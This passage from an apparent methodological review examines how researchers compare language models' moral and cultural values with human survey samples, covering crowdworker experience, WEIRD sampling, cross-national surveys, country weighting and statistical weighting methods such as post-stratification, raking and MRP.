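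Writing and testing new cases takes time, and researchers can't compare the answers directly with decades of trolley results. Small changes to an old case may not be enough to stop people from answering from habit. *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a study of the Cognitive Reflection Test, warns that experienced workers can mistake a similar question for the one they know. If a researcher changes the footbridge case so that the man agrees to be pushed, some participants may miss the change and give their usual answer. The model would then seem to react to his consent more strongly than people do, even if the people who noticed the change reacted as strongly as the model.

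Researchers can also keep a list of participants' account numbers, which they can share with other laboratories, and exclude anyone on it. This catches people who have forgotten an earlier study, but not those who read about the case in a book or saw it in a study by someone who doesn't share data. Excluding past participants also shrinks the pool. A laboratory that can reach 7,300 people and needs 1,000 new ones for each study would run out after seven studies, unless it waited for newcomers. *Reducing the number of non-naïve participants in Mechanical Turk samples* (Meyers, Walker and colleagues, 2020) describes the available solutions as usually costly, slow and of mixed effectiveness.

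Researchers can also admit only people who have done few studies. Robinson and colleagues report that this can be done without losing data quality. However, new accounts have little history to judge them by, so researchers would need other ways to detect false identities.

Commercial panels are another source of newcomers, because their members mostly answer market research surveys and rarely see psychology experiments. However, their members also answer more carelessly. Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Online panels in social science research*, began a survey with four simple vocabulary questions. On Mechanical Turk, 94% of participants answered all four correctly, compared with 68% on Prime Panels, a service that draws on several commercial panels. At those rates, a researcher who needed 1,000 people who pass would have to recruit about 1,060 from Mechanical Turk but nearly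 1,500 from Prime Panels.

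## US online samples used to speak for humanity

Researchers often compare a model with people from one or a few countries and then write about "humans". Hendrycks and colleagues put "shared human values" in the title of their paper on ETHICS, although their workers came from the United States, Canada and Britain. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) object to this habit and give several examples, including a study that claimed GPT-3 "scores similarly to human samples" in personality.

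To get from "the model agrees with US participants" to "the model agrees with humans", a researcher needs four premises:

1. The sample gives the right figure for US adults.
2. People elsewhere answer about as Americans do, or Americans fall near the middle of the world's range.
3. The question means the same thing in other languages and countries.
4. There is a justified way to combine the countries into one figure for humanity.

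Better sampling within the United States helps only with the first premise. Suppose a perfect survey finds that 70% of Americans accept some act. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so based on that survey alone, the figure for humanity could be anywhere from about 3%, if nobody else accepts the act, to about 99%, if everybody else does.

### The WEIRD critique

Psychologists also generalised from mostly American samples to all of humanity, long before anyone tested language models. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, introduced the label WEIRD for the rich Western societies that supply most research participants. They cite an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's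 population.

Henrich and colleagues accept that a narrow sample can represent humanity if there is good evidence that people everywhere respond alike, or if the sample comes from near the centre of the human range. But they reviewed research on subjects including visual perception, fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning, and found that Western participants were often at one end of that range.

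Part of their evidence on morality concerns the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that children first judge right and wrong by consequences for themselves, then learn to follow their group's rules, and that some people later reason from abstract principles of justice and individual rights. A review of studies from 27 countries found this last kind of reasoning in every Western urban sample but in none of the small-scale societies. Schooling doesn't fully explain the difference, because academic staff at Kuwait University also scored lower than typical Western adults. However, Kohlberg's top level closely resembles the principles in Western constitutions, so his scale may miss other kinds of careful moral reasoning.

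Western research participants judge acts mainly by harm and justice. Many people elsewhere, and religious conservatives in the West, also consider the duties of a person's role and the sanctity of the body, so they may condemn choices about food, sex or hygiene that hurt nobody. If US crowdworkers both write and judge a benchmark's scenarios, such cases may rarely appear, and a model could score highly without being tested on questions where much of the world would disagree with it.

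Henrich and colleagues expect a full accounting to show many similarities between societies, and they describe some. In one set of cooperation experiments, people's willingness to punish those who contributed little did not differ between populations after adjustment for age, sex and other background traits. The review leaves out personal values because researchers already expect those to differ between societies, so the default assumption for questions about divorce or abortion should be that countries differ.

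In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) agree that narrow recruitment does a lot of harm but question some of the evidence for deep psychological differences. They argue that people in different societies may behave differently in economic games because they interpret the situation differently. The same could happen with a moral scenario. Suppose a doctor doesn't tell a patient about her terminal diagnosis. Readers in a country where doctors usually inform the family first may assume that her relatives know, while American readers may assume that nobody does. The two groups could then disagree about the doctor despite sharing the same values. Researchers can check for this by asking participants what they assumed.

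### Which moral judgments vary

The largest study of moral judgments across countries is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Awad and colleagues. Visitors to a website from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not save everyone. They generally preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Muslim-majority countries.

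These visitors were volunteers who found the site themselves, and many were young, male and college-educated. The study is therefore weak evidence about how many people in any country hold a view. It could also misstate the differences between countries. For instance, if internet users in Pakistan and the United States resemble each other more than the two populations do, the true differences are larger than the study's estimates.

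Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated US trolley experiments in 45 countries to test whether the same factors affected people's judgments, rather than to compare overall acceptance of sacrificing one person to save others. They varied whether the person had to use physical force on the victim, and whether the victim's death was a means of saving the others or a side effect. Physical force made people less willing to accept the sacrifice in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the Western group, force also mattered more when the death was a means, but the evidence for the other two groups was inconclusive. A researcher could therefore reasonably say that a model shares a widespread human reluctance to use force, but a claim that it combines force and intention "as humans do" would so far rest mainly on Western participants. Participating laboratories recruited the volunteers,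 so these were not national probability samples.

The Greatest Good Benchmark, by Marraffini and colleagues, provides the best evidence that US or English-language samples are not always unusual. It cites a study in which 15,420 Latin Americans answered the utilitarianism scale in Spanish. Their averages were only 0.23 points (beneficence) and 0.07 points (harm) above those of the English-speaking sample. Individual answers in the English sample had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so these gaps are about 0.19 and 0.06 standard deviations. Chance could easily explain the smaller gap but probably not the larger one, since the English sample's average for beneficence has a margin of error of about 0.14 points.

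Marraffini and colleagues call this strong evidence that the averages aren't specific to one small community. That seems right, but answers from ten countries in one region can't show how people in Ethiopia or Pakistan would answer. Similar averages can also hide different answers to individual statements, such as one about innocent people dying as collateral damage.

### Which people the models resemble

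To compare a model's answers with those of people in different countries, Atari and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey. They used the survey's seventh round, based on interviews with 94,278 people in 65 nations between 2017 and 2022. They sampled 1,000 answers from the model for each question and had 262 variables left after cleaning the data.

Over all the variables, the model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The team then tested whether its resemblance to people declined with cultural distance from the United States:

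1. For each nation, they correlated people's average answers with the model's answers across all the variables.
2. They took each nation's cultural distance from the United States from work by Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020), who had calculated it from earlier rounds of the World Values Survey. Their measure adapts a statistic that geneticists use to compare populations.
3. They correlated the two sets of figures for the 49 nations that had both.

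The correlation was −0.70, so the further a nation was from the United States culturally, the less the model's answers tended to resemble those of its people. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (0.70² = 0.49).

This is strong evidence of a pattern but weaker evidence about its cause. The cultural distances come from the same series of surveys as the answers, so a model that resembles Americans on these questions will almost inevitably be less similar to the nations whose answers differ most from Americans'. The correlation therefore partly repeats the finding that the model was close to the United States. The model's resemblance to a nation correlated even more strongly with that nation's human development and income per person (0.85 for each), so the model may reflect rich societies in general rather than American culture in particular.

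A model can resemble Americans more than any other population and still differ substantially from them. Atari and colleagues found that on some dimensions of the data the model was an outlier compared with every human population. This is compatible with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that none of their nine models matched the US public well.

The model, which the review *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies as GPT-3.5, is now old. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, expressed values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

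Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated that test with 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models from the United States, Europe and China. The test uses ten survey questions to place each country on a map with two axes, one running from concern with survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed, and all ten fell in the self-expressive half, where Western countries tend to be. The other two refused too many questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused the questions about whether homosexuality and abortion were justifiable.

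The models' exact positions were much less reliable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 map units, the same as the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 42% of model-question pairs, the noise from rewording and repeated sampling was larger than the typical difference between models. Nguyen and Ahmad's results therefore support the claim that models lean towards Western values, but undermine any claim that a particular model is "closest to Sweden".

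Other recent tests also find a gap, though not always in the same direction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared 840 answers that GPT-5.4, a Claude model and a Gemini model gave to personal dilemmas with World Values Survey results for ten countries. On average the models were more individualist than the people surveyed, with the largest gaps in Nigeria (1.85 points on the study's scale) and India (0.82). For Japan they were 0.43 points less individualist than the public, which the paper attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japanese culture.

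Asking a model questions in a country's language doesn't close the gap between its answers and those of people there. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When asked in English with no country named, the models gave answers that were 0.31 to 0.37 away from those of people in 13 countries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Translating the questions moved Gemini slightly closer to the people who speak each language and the other three slightly further away. Part of the gap is unrelated to culture, because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the spread of answers in a country. On a yes-or-no question that splits a country 60 to 40, even the more popular answer is 0.4 away.

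Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked the older model GPT-4o-mini moral questions in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging almost completely in every language, and more strongly than people in most countries did. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce and euthanasia, its answers stayed near the range found in Western countries, so they differed much more from the answers of people elsewhere. Comparing the model only with a US sample would therefore show its unusual strictness about bribery but miss most of its disagreement with people in other countries about sex and family.

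### Using cross-national surveys as the reference

Researchers who want to make claims about several countries need human answers from those countries, which crowdwork platforms often can't supply. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) wanted people in five countries to judge whether a model's replies were typical of local values. They recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific, but the platform had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the study there. PRISM drew people from 75 countries, but over 40% of them came from the United States and Britain.

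National surveys reach further. The table shows how researchers have used them.

| Study | Human answers | Countries | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and colleagues | World Values Survey, 2017–2022 | 65 (49 for cultural distance) | Gave its own answers |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | Integrated Values Survey, 10 questions | 88 | Answered as an average or typical person |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | World Values Survey, 101 questions | 13 | Gave its own answers, played a person from the country, or predicted that person's answer |
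| *EvalMORAAL* | World Values Survey, 19 topics; Pew, 8 topics | 55; 39 | Judged what is acceptable in each country's culture |

Only a model's own answers can show whether it agrees with anyone. In *EvalMORAAL*, 20 models recalled the social norms of a named country and then judged whether an act was acceptable in that culture. Their scores correlated at 0.82 with survey results in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. This suggests the models have better information about Western norms, but it doesn't show whose norms they share. The same caution applies to GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues built in 2023 from World Values Survey and Pew questions. According to Wedgwood and colleagues, some of its prompts were about how someone from a particular country would respond, and naming a country could lead models to give stereotyped reasons.

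The Integrated Values Survey combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart. Agarwal and colleagues report that its latest round covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, using trained interviewers, a shared questionnaire and national samples of typically at least 1,200 people. This makes it a far better basis for claims about many countries than any crowdworker sample. But samples described as "nationally representative" can still differ in how each country's organisers drew them and how many people refused to answer.

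World Values Survey participants also answer in different ways, most of them face to face at home and others by post, online or by telephone. If one country mostly used interviewers and another used web forms, social desirability bias could explain part of the difference between their answers, and a model would then seem closer to one public for a reason unrelated to values.

Translation can also shift answers. In some languages the nearest word to "justifiable" may mean "legally defensible", and in others "understandable". Translators can reduce this problem but can't guarantee that a 4 on a ten-point scale means the same everywhere. Comparing how each country ranks the acts is safer than comparing scores, because a word that makes everyone a little stricter shifts the scores for all the acts.

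Many countries have no usable data, and researchers lose more countries when they require an answer to every question. Nguyen and Ahmad kept 88 countries for this reason, compared with 107 in the study they repeated. A country's data can also exclude some of its people. Wedgwood and colleagues compared models with people interviewed in Hindi in India and in French in Canada, so their figure for "India" leaves out speakers of Tamil, Bengali and many other languages.

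Researchers can add errors when they turn answers into scores. *EvalMORAAL* converts the World Values Survey's ten-point answers to a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to +1 (always justifiable) and counts refusals as 0. If 20% of a country refuses to answer a question about homosexuality and everyone else says "never", its score is −0.8 instead of −1. A country where the subject is too sensitive to discuss therefore looks more tolerant than it is.

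For the Pew questions, *EvalMORAAL* also gives 0 to the answer "not a moral issue". In Pew's 2025 US figures, 47% called abortion "morally wrong" and 21% "acceptable", which would give a score of −0.26. A country where 63% answered "wrong" and 37% "acceptable" would get the same score, although a much larger share of its people condemn abortion.

### What counts as humanity's answer

Even perfect surveys of every country would not give a single figure for humanity until someone decided how much each country should count. If $h_c$ is the percentage of people in country $c$ who accept an act and $w_c$ is the country's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, the combined figure is

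$$H=\sum_c w_c h_c.$$

Suppose 70% of people accept the act in the United States, 20% in India and 10% in Nigeria. If each country has equal weight, acceptance is (70 + 20 + 10)/3, or about 33%. If the countries are weighted by population (roughly 340 million, 1.45 billion and 230 million), it is about 27%. If only adults count, it is about 29%, because children make up a larger share of the population in India and Nigeria than in the United States.

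The choice of weights can change which model looks best. A model that accepts the act in 35% of runs is closer to the equal-weight figure than one that accepts it in 26%, but the second model is closer to the population-weighted figure. If the answers are pooled without weights, each country's influence depends on how many people were recruited there. With 800 Americans, 150 Indians and 50 Nigerians, the "human" figure would be about 60%.

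Weighting by population counts every person equally, but it lets a few very large countries dominate the result. Weighting countries equally keeps small societies from being outvoted, but it gives each citizen of Andorra about 3,000 times the influence of a citizen of Pakistan. It also favours Europe, which has many small countries with good surveys. Studies that treat each country as one data point, including Atari and colleagues' and *EvalMORAAL*, weight countries equally, whether or not this is intended as a position on fairness. More data can't settle which weighting is right, because the choice depends on how much each person or country should count.

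A single average can also make a model look closer to people than it is to the people of any country. For a model with percentage $m$,

$$\left|m-\sum_c w_c h_c\right|\;\le\;\sum_c w_c\,|m-h_c|.$$

The left side is the model's distance from the average of the countries, and the right side is the average of its distances from each country. A model that accepts the act in 30% of runs is about 3 points from the equal-weight figure of 33%. But it is 40 points from the United States, 10 from India and 20 from Nigeria, which average more than 23. Judged by the equal-weight figure, the model would seem to agree closely with humanity, even though it differs from every population compared by at least 10 points.

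Researchers can avoid this by scoring the model against each country separately, publishing all the scores, and stating the weighting rule if they also report an average. In the example above, the scores would be 0.60 for the United States, 0.90 for India and 0.80 for Nigeria. A paper with only the US score can report agreement or disagreement with Americans, and its title should say "Americans" instead of "humans".

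## What weighting can and cannot correct

Researchers can weight people within a country as well as whole countries. Weighting can correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in a sample if the researchers measured the traits that define those groups, but it cannot correct false answers.

### Post-stratification

The simplest method, post-stratification, sorts respondents into groups after the survey and combines the group averages in the population's proportions:

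$$\hat y=\sum_g P_g\,\bar y_g.$$

Here $P_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, and $\bar y_g$ is the average answer of its members in the sample. Weighting each respondent by $P_g/S_g$, where $S_g$ is the group's share of the sample, produces the same result.

Suppose 40% of a population are graduates, and 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates accept some act. Acceptance in the population is then 58%. In a crowdworker pool with the same acceptance rates within each group but 65% graduates, it is 63%. Post-stratification gives each graduate a weight of 0.40/0.65 = 0.62 and each non-graduate a weight of 0.60/0.35 = 1.71, which returns the estimate to 58%.

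The method works under two conditions:

1. Within each group, whether a person takes part is unrelated to her answer.
2. Every group has members in the sample.

The first condition fails if the non-graduates in the pool differ from other non-graduates. If 62% of them accept the act instead of 50%, the raw figure is 67.2% and the weighted figure is 65.2%, so weighting removes only 2 points of a 9.2-point error. A model that accepts the act in 65% of runs would seem to match the public almost exactly, although it is seven points more permissive. The researcher could not detect this by checking the share of graduates, because weighting sets it to 40% whether or not the condition holds.

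The second condition fails when a group is missing altogether. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, point out that online opt-in samples left out the more than 10% of Americans who did not use the internet. Weighting cannot correct for a missing group because the sample has no respondents from that group to weight. A researcher can merge an empty group with a similar one, but this assumes that both would have given the same answers on average.

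Unequal weights also make an estimate less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the size of an equally weighted sample with about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 650 graduates and 350 non-graduates in the pool, the effective sample size after weighting is about 784 instead of 1,000. The margin of error rises from about 3.1 to 3.5 points, a small increase compared with the five-point error that weighting removes.

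Post-stratification can correct effects too. In the earlier doctor example, a pool with too few religious people showed an effect of 17 points, and weighting the two groups equally, to match the population, gives the correct 12.5. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for the effect would grow from about 6.2 to 7.7 points, because half the result would now depend on the 200 respondents in the more religious group. Weighting would still be worthwhile, since the typical total error would fall from about 5.5 points to 4.

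### Adjusting for many traits at once

Dividing people by several traits quickly produces more groups than a survey can fill. Four age groups, two sexes, three levels of education, four ethnic groups and nine regions make 864 combinations, and many of them would have no members in a sample of 1,000.

Raking avoids this problem by matching one trait at a time. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents are under 40 and 60 are graduates, while each group makes up 40% of the population. The researcher first adjusts the weights to correct the age shares, then adjusts them again to correct the education shares. The second step slightly disturbs the age shares, so she repeats both steps until neither trait needs further correction.

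| Group | Respondents | After matching age | After matching education | Final weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates under 40 | 40 | 26.7 | 18.8 | 20 |
| Non-graduates under 40 | 20 | 13.3 | 18.5 | 20 |
| Older graduates | 20 | 30 | 21.2 | 20 |
| Older non-graduates | 20 | 30 | 41.5 | 40 |

Raking requires only the population total for each trait, but it can get the combinations wrong. If the population actually had 25% younger graduates and 45% older non-graduates, younger people and graduates would still each total 40%, and raking would still put the two groups at 20% and 40%. Researchers can add combinations as targets where they have the figures, as Mercer and colleagues did for every pair of demographic traits.

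Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the sample. The researcher combines the opt-in respondents with people from a high-quality population dataset, then fits a model that predicts which source each person came from. A respondent's weight is the probability that she came from the population data divided by the probability that she came from the opt-in sample. Someone with a typical crowdworker's profile might have probabilities of 20% and 80%, and so a weight of 0.25, while someone whose profile is rare among crowdworkers might have 90% and 10%, and a weight of 9. Such large differences in weight can make the results much less precise.

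This method needs a dataset that records every trait for the same people. No US government survey measures party, ideology or religion, so Mercer and colleagues built a "synthetic population" by using a statistical model to add the missing traits to a large census survey. They also used this synthetic population for matching, which finds the most similar opt-in respondent for each of 1,500 people in it and discards the rest of the respondents.

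Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) keeps the many small groups but estimates each group's answer with a model, which uses information from similar groups when a group has few members. It then weights each estimate by the group's share of the population. Suppose that four of the five older, religious non-graduates in a sample accept an act, while the model predicts 55% from the answers of older people, religious people and non-graduates in general. If groups typically differ from such predictions by about ten points, the estimate for this group will be about 59%, because five answers carry little information. If the group had 100 members and 80 accepted the act, the estimate would be 75%.

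MRP requires a separate model for each question. Mercer and colleagues say it may be the best choice when one result matters most, as in an election, but is inefficient for a survey on many topics. It would be even less efficient for a moral benchmark with thousands of items.

*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples* concludes that the choice of traits matters much more than the choice of method. A 2018 blog post in reply, *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis*, mostly agrees but argues that methods such as MRP can make a big difference because they let researchers adjust for more traits. The two positions are compatible, since adding relevant traits makes the first condition more plausible and MRP makes it practical to add them. But even an elaborate model can't adjust for something nobody measured, such as how much a person trusts websites.

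### Why a bigger sample may not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma.$$

- $f$ is the share of the population that is in the sample.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. For a yes-or-no question on which a share $p$ says "yes", it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.
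- $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. It is positive if people who accept the act are more likely to take part.

Meng's formula follows from the definition of an average. If $R$ is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, the error equals the covariance of $R$ with the answer, divided by $f$. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so writing the covariance as the correlation times the standard deviations of $R$ and the answer gives the formula.

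A tiny correlation can cause a large error when the population is large. If the pool in the example has 1,000 people and the population is 260 million adults, $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ is about 510 and $\sigma$ is 0.49. A correlation of less than 0.0004 then produces the whole 9.2-point error. Random selection with full response would keep the correlation near zero, apart from chance. Researchers who use weighting try to reduce the correlation afterwards, using the traits they know about.

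Recruiting more volunteers of the same kinds does not reduce the error, because $\rho$ grows along with $f$. However many people it contains, the unweighted pool is no more accurate than a random sample of 29 people, which would typically be off by about 9.2 points. Weighting reduces the error to 7.2 points, equivalent to that of a random sample of about 47 people. Kish's figure of 784 accounts only for the precision lost through unequal weights, so a researcher who reported it as the sample's effective size would greatly overstate the sample's accuracy.

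Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election, using a large academic survey in which Trump voters were slightly underrepresented (the correlation $\rho$ was about −0.005). With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Meng describes this as a 99.98% reduction in sample size.

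The best-known demonstration comes from surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, which could later be checked against official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three weighted US surveys with those records. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, overstated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A Census Bureau survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, overstated it by 14 points. A weekly Axios-Ipsos survey of about 1,000 people from a probability panel came much closer.

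The two large surveys had very narrow margins of error, which made their wrong answers look almost certain. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, attributes this to error bars that cover only sampling error, not total error.

The pattern was similar in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a weighted survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a survey of about 2,700. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with the known vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 percentage points, and the confidence intervals of 29 surveys excluded the true rate.

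These surveys asked about a fact, and some people may have falsely claimed to be vaccinated, so selection may not explain the whole error. But the results are strong evidence against assuming a crowdworker dataset is accurate because it is large.

### How much error weighting removed in practice

Mercer and colleagues tested raking, matching, propensity weighting and combinations of them on more than 30,000 opt-in interviews from June and July 2016. The interviews came from three suppliers that had filled the same demographic quotas. The team drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people and weighted each sample once on age, sex, education, ethnicity and region, and once on these plus party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity. They then compared the weighted answers with 24 known values.

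Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 points. Weighting on demographic traits reduced it to about 7.6, and adding the political traits reduced it to 6.0 with the best method and 6.3 with raking alone. The best result removed less than a third of the error.

Weighting helped most when the added traits were closely related to the question. For questions about political engagement, such as voting and contacting officials, weighting on demographic traits reduced the average error from 22.3 points to 19.4, and adding political traits reduced it to 10.6. For questions about household composition and other personal characteristics, the choice of traits made little difference.

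Weighting increased the error on personal finances. The volunteers were better educated than the public but also poorer. Giving more weight to people with less education corrected the education figures but made the sample poorer still. Prolific's late-2024 sample also had more degrees and lower incomes than the public, so weighting it on education but not income could have the same effect. If poorer people judge theft or cheating on benefits differently, such weighting would also shift the sample's answers to moral questions.

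Mercer and colleagues had no known values to check opinions against, but they could measure how far weighting moved the estimates. Demographic weighting left approval of President Obama almost unchanged at 56%, and adding political traits lowered it to 52%. Support for legalising marijuana fell from 61% to 58%, and the share who saw a lot of discrimination against gay and lesbian people fell from 60% to 57%. The share who said immigrants strengthen the country moved by only one point. They thought the more Republican results fitted other surveys better, but could not be certain that those results were more accurate.

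Sample size made almost no difference to accuracy. With raking on both sets of traits, the average error was 6.3 points for samples of 2,000 people and for samples of 8,000. The margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5, partly because the samples of 8,000 were drawn from about 10,000 people and so mostly contained the same people. With fresh samples, the margin would be nearer one point, which is still far smaller than the average error.

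Weighting would have left almost all of the gap between the Prolific and Ipsos samples on the moral status of AI. It may correct more of the gap in political attitudes between Mechanical Turk workers and population samples, since Levay, Freese and Druckman traced much of that gap to easily measured traits.

Weighting also changes little when a sample already closely matches the population's demographics. Cheng and colleagues recruited a Prolific sample that matched the country on gender, ethnicity, education and age, so weighting by those traits would barely have changed the answers, regardless of any other ways the sample differed from the population.

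### False answers, borrowed answers and experience

Weighting can make bogus answers count for more. Suppose that 10% of an opt-in sample say they are Hispanic, compared with 17% of the population, so each of these respondents gets a weight of 1.7. If 19% of them habitually answer "Yes", as in Pew's 2021 test, weighting raises the share of the total sample made up of these habitual yes-sayers from 1.9% to 3.2%.

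Sen and Lahiri (2024), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, examined this problem in Pew's data from that test. They used 12 yes-or-no questions with known answers and applied propensity weights based on age, gender, race, education and region. The three opt-in samples had average errors of 9.1, 9.2 and 6.5 points, slightly worse than the 8.7, 8.4 and 6.1 points with Pew's own weights. Among Hispanic adults, the errors were 14.3 to 16.6 points, compared with 13.0 to 13.8 with Pew's weights. These results show that a more sophisticated method can leave nearly all of the error in place. They don't show that propensity weighting is a worse method, because Pew's weights also covered party and religion.

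Weighting also cannot correct for answers that respondents take from a language model. If the tested model supplies 30% of the answers in every demographic group, the measured gap between the model and the sample is 30% smaller than it would otherwise be, with or without weighting. If some groups use models more than others, weighting changes the size of this distortion but does not remove it. Correcting it would require knowing which respondents used a model and for which answers.

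Weighting on experience is possible in principle, but it can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose that 95% of US adults have never judged a footbridge case, while only 100 of 1,000 crowdworkers are new to it. Matching the population would give each newcomer a weight of 9.5 and each experienced worker a weight of about 0.06. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size would be about 111, so the researcher might as well analyse the newcomers alone. Neither approach would correct for the newcomers having chosen to join the platform.

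Missing countries violate the second condition. A researcher with only American respondents can't estimate how Nigerians would answer by giving some Americans larger weights. A few Nigerian emigrants in the sample would make the calculation possible, but each would then represent tens of millions of people who have never left the country.

### Correcting the answers themselves

Sen and Lahiri also tried to remove the errors that remained after weighting. For each question and age group, they calculated how much two of the opt-in samples differed on average from two of Pew's probability panels. They then subtracted this difference from the weighted answers of the third opt-in sample. Its average error across the age groups fell from 6.9 points to 3.2, and its largest error fell from 22 points to 9.

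This is a large improvement, and it was measured on a sample that had not been used to calculate the correction. The correction worked because the three opt-in samples had similar faults. It also required probability samples that had answered the same questions. To correct answers to a new moral dilemma, a researcher would first have to put the dilemma to randomly selected people, and their answers would already give her an estimate for the public. The method is more useful when she can reuse an earlier correction, for instance when repeating a survey with the same supplier.

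Sen and Lahiri propose another method for researchers who have only one survey of each kind. They trained a model on a probability panel to predict people's answers from their age, ethnicity, education, gender and region, then replaced the volunteers' answers with its predictions. The average error was 2.6 points, compared with 2.4 for the panel alone. This accuracy comes from the panel, because the method discards the volunteers' answers and keeps only their background traits.

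### Adding a small random sample

A researcher who can't afford a large probability sample could combine a small one with many volunteers. If the random sample's estimate has a variance of $v_1$, and the opt-in estimate has a variance of $v_2$ and a bias of $\epsilon$, the combination with the smallest typical error gives the opt-in estimate a share of

$$\frac{v_1}{\epsilon^2+v_1+v_2}.$$

Sen and Lahiri take this rule from earlier work by Elliott and Haviland. It gives the volunteers more weight when the random sample is small and less when the volunteers' bias is large. For a question that divides people about evenly, an estimate from 200 randomly selected adults would typically be off by 3.5 percentage points. The next table shows what 5,000 volunteers would add.

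| Bias of the opt-in estimate | Share given to the volunteers | Typical error after combining | Random respondents the volunteers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 74% | 1.8 points | 556 |
| 6 points | 26% | 3.1 points | 68 |

With a bias of six percentage points, an estimate from 5,000 volunteers is as accurate as one from 68 random respondents, and a million volunteers would raise that number only to 69. The researcher would do better to pay for another 70 random interviews.

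She also has to know the bias. If she estimates it by comparing her two samples, the difference has a margin of error of about seven points, so she can't tell a bias of two points from one of six.

Sen and Lahiri tested a version that corrects the opt-in answers before combining them. They reduced the third probability panel to smaller and smaller samples, combined each with the full opt-in sample, and measured the average error in percentage points.

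| People from the probability panel | Panel alone | Combined with the corrected opt-in sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4,912 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 4.7 |

The opt-in sample added almost nothing to a panel of nearly 5,000 people but helped a good deal when the panel had only 100. However, the correction was calculated from the other two probability panels, which had about 5,000 people each. A researcher with only 100 randomly selected people could not have calculated it as well, so the last row overstates how much the opt-in sample would help her.

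Enns and colleagues tested simpler mixtures with data from the 2022 Collaborative Midterm Survey. They drew samples of 1,000 people, varied the share from the probability part of the survey from 0% to 100%, and repeated each mixture 500 times. Estimates of the House vote improved slightly as the probability share rose. For the number of births, the most accurate mixture had about 30% probability respondents. For internet access, an all-probability sample did best overall.

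The result for births was probably luck. When a mixture is more accurate than either of its parts, the parts usually have errors in opposite directions that partly cancel out. A researcher studying a moral question has no known value to test proportions against, and the proportion that worked for births would have been a poor choice for internet access.

### Weighting the annotators behind a model

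Developers can apply the same idea to training data. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies the labels of underrepresented annotators. A developer calculates each annotator's post-stratification weight, scales all the weights by a constant to bring them close to whole numbers, and includes each label that many times.

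The team tested PAIR in a simulation, starting from real labels on 3,000 tweets. Half of the simulated population was less likely than the original annotators to find a tweet offensive and half was more likely, with differences of 5 to 30 percentage points in either direction. A representative dataset had six labels from each type for every tweet. An unbalanced one had six labels from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type, and PAIR corrected the imbalance by including those three labels twice.

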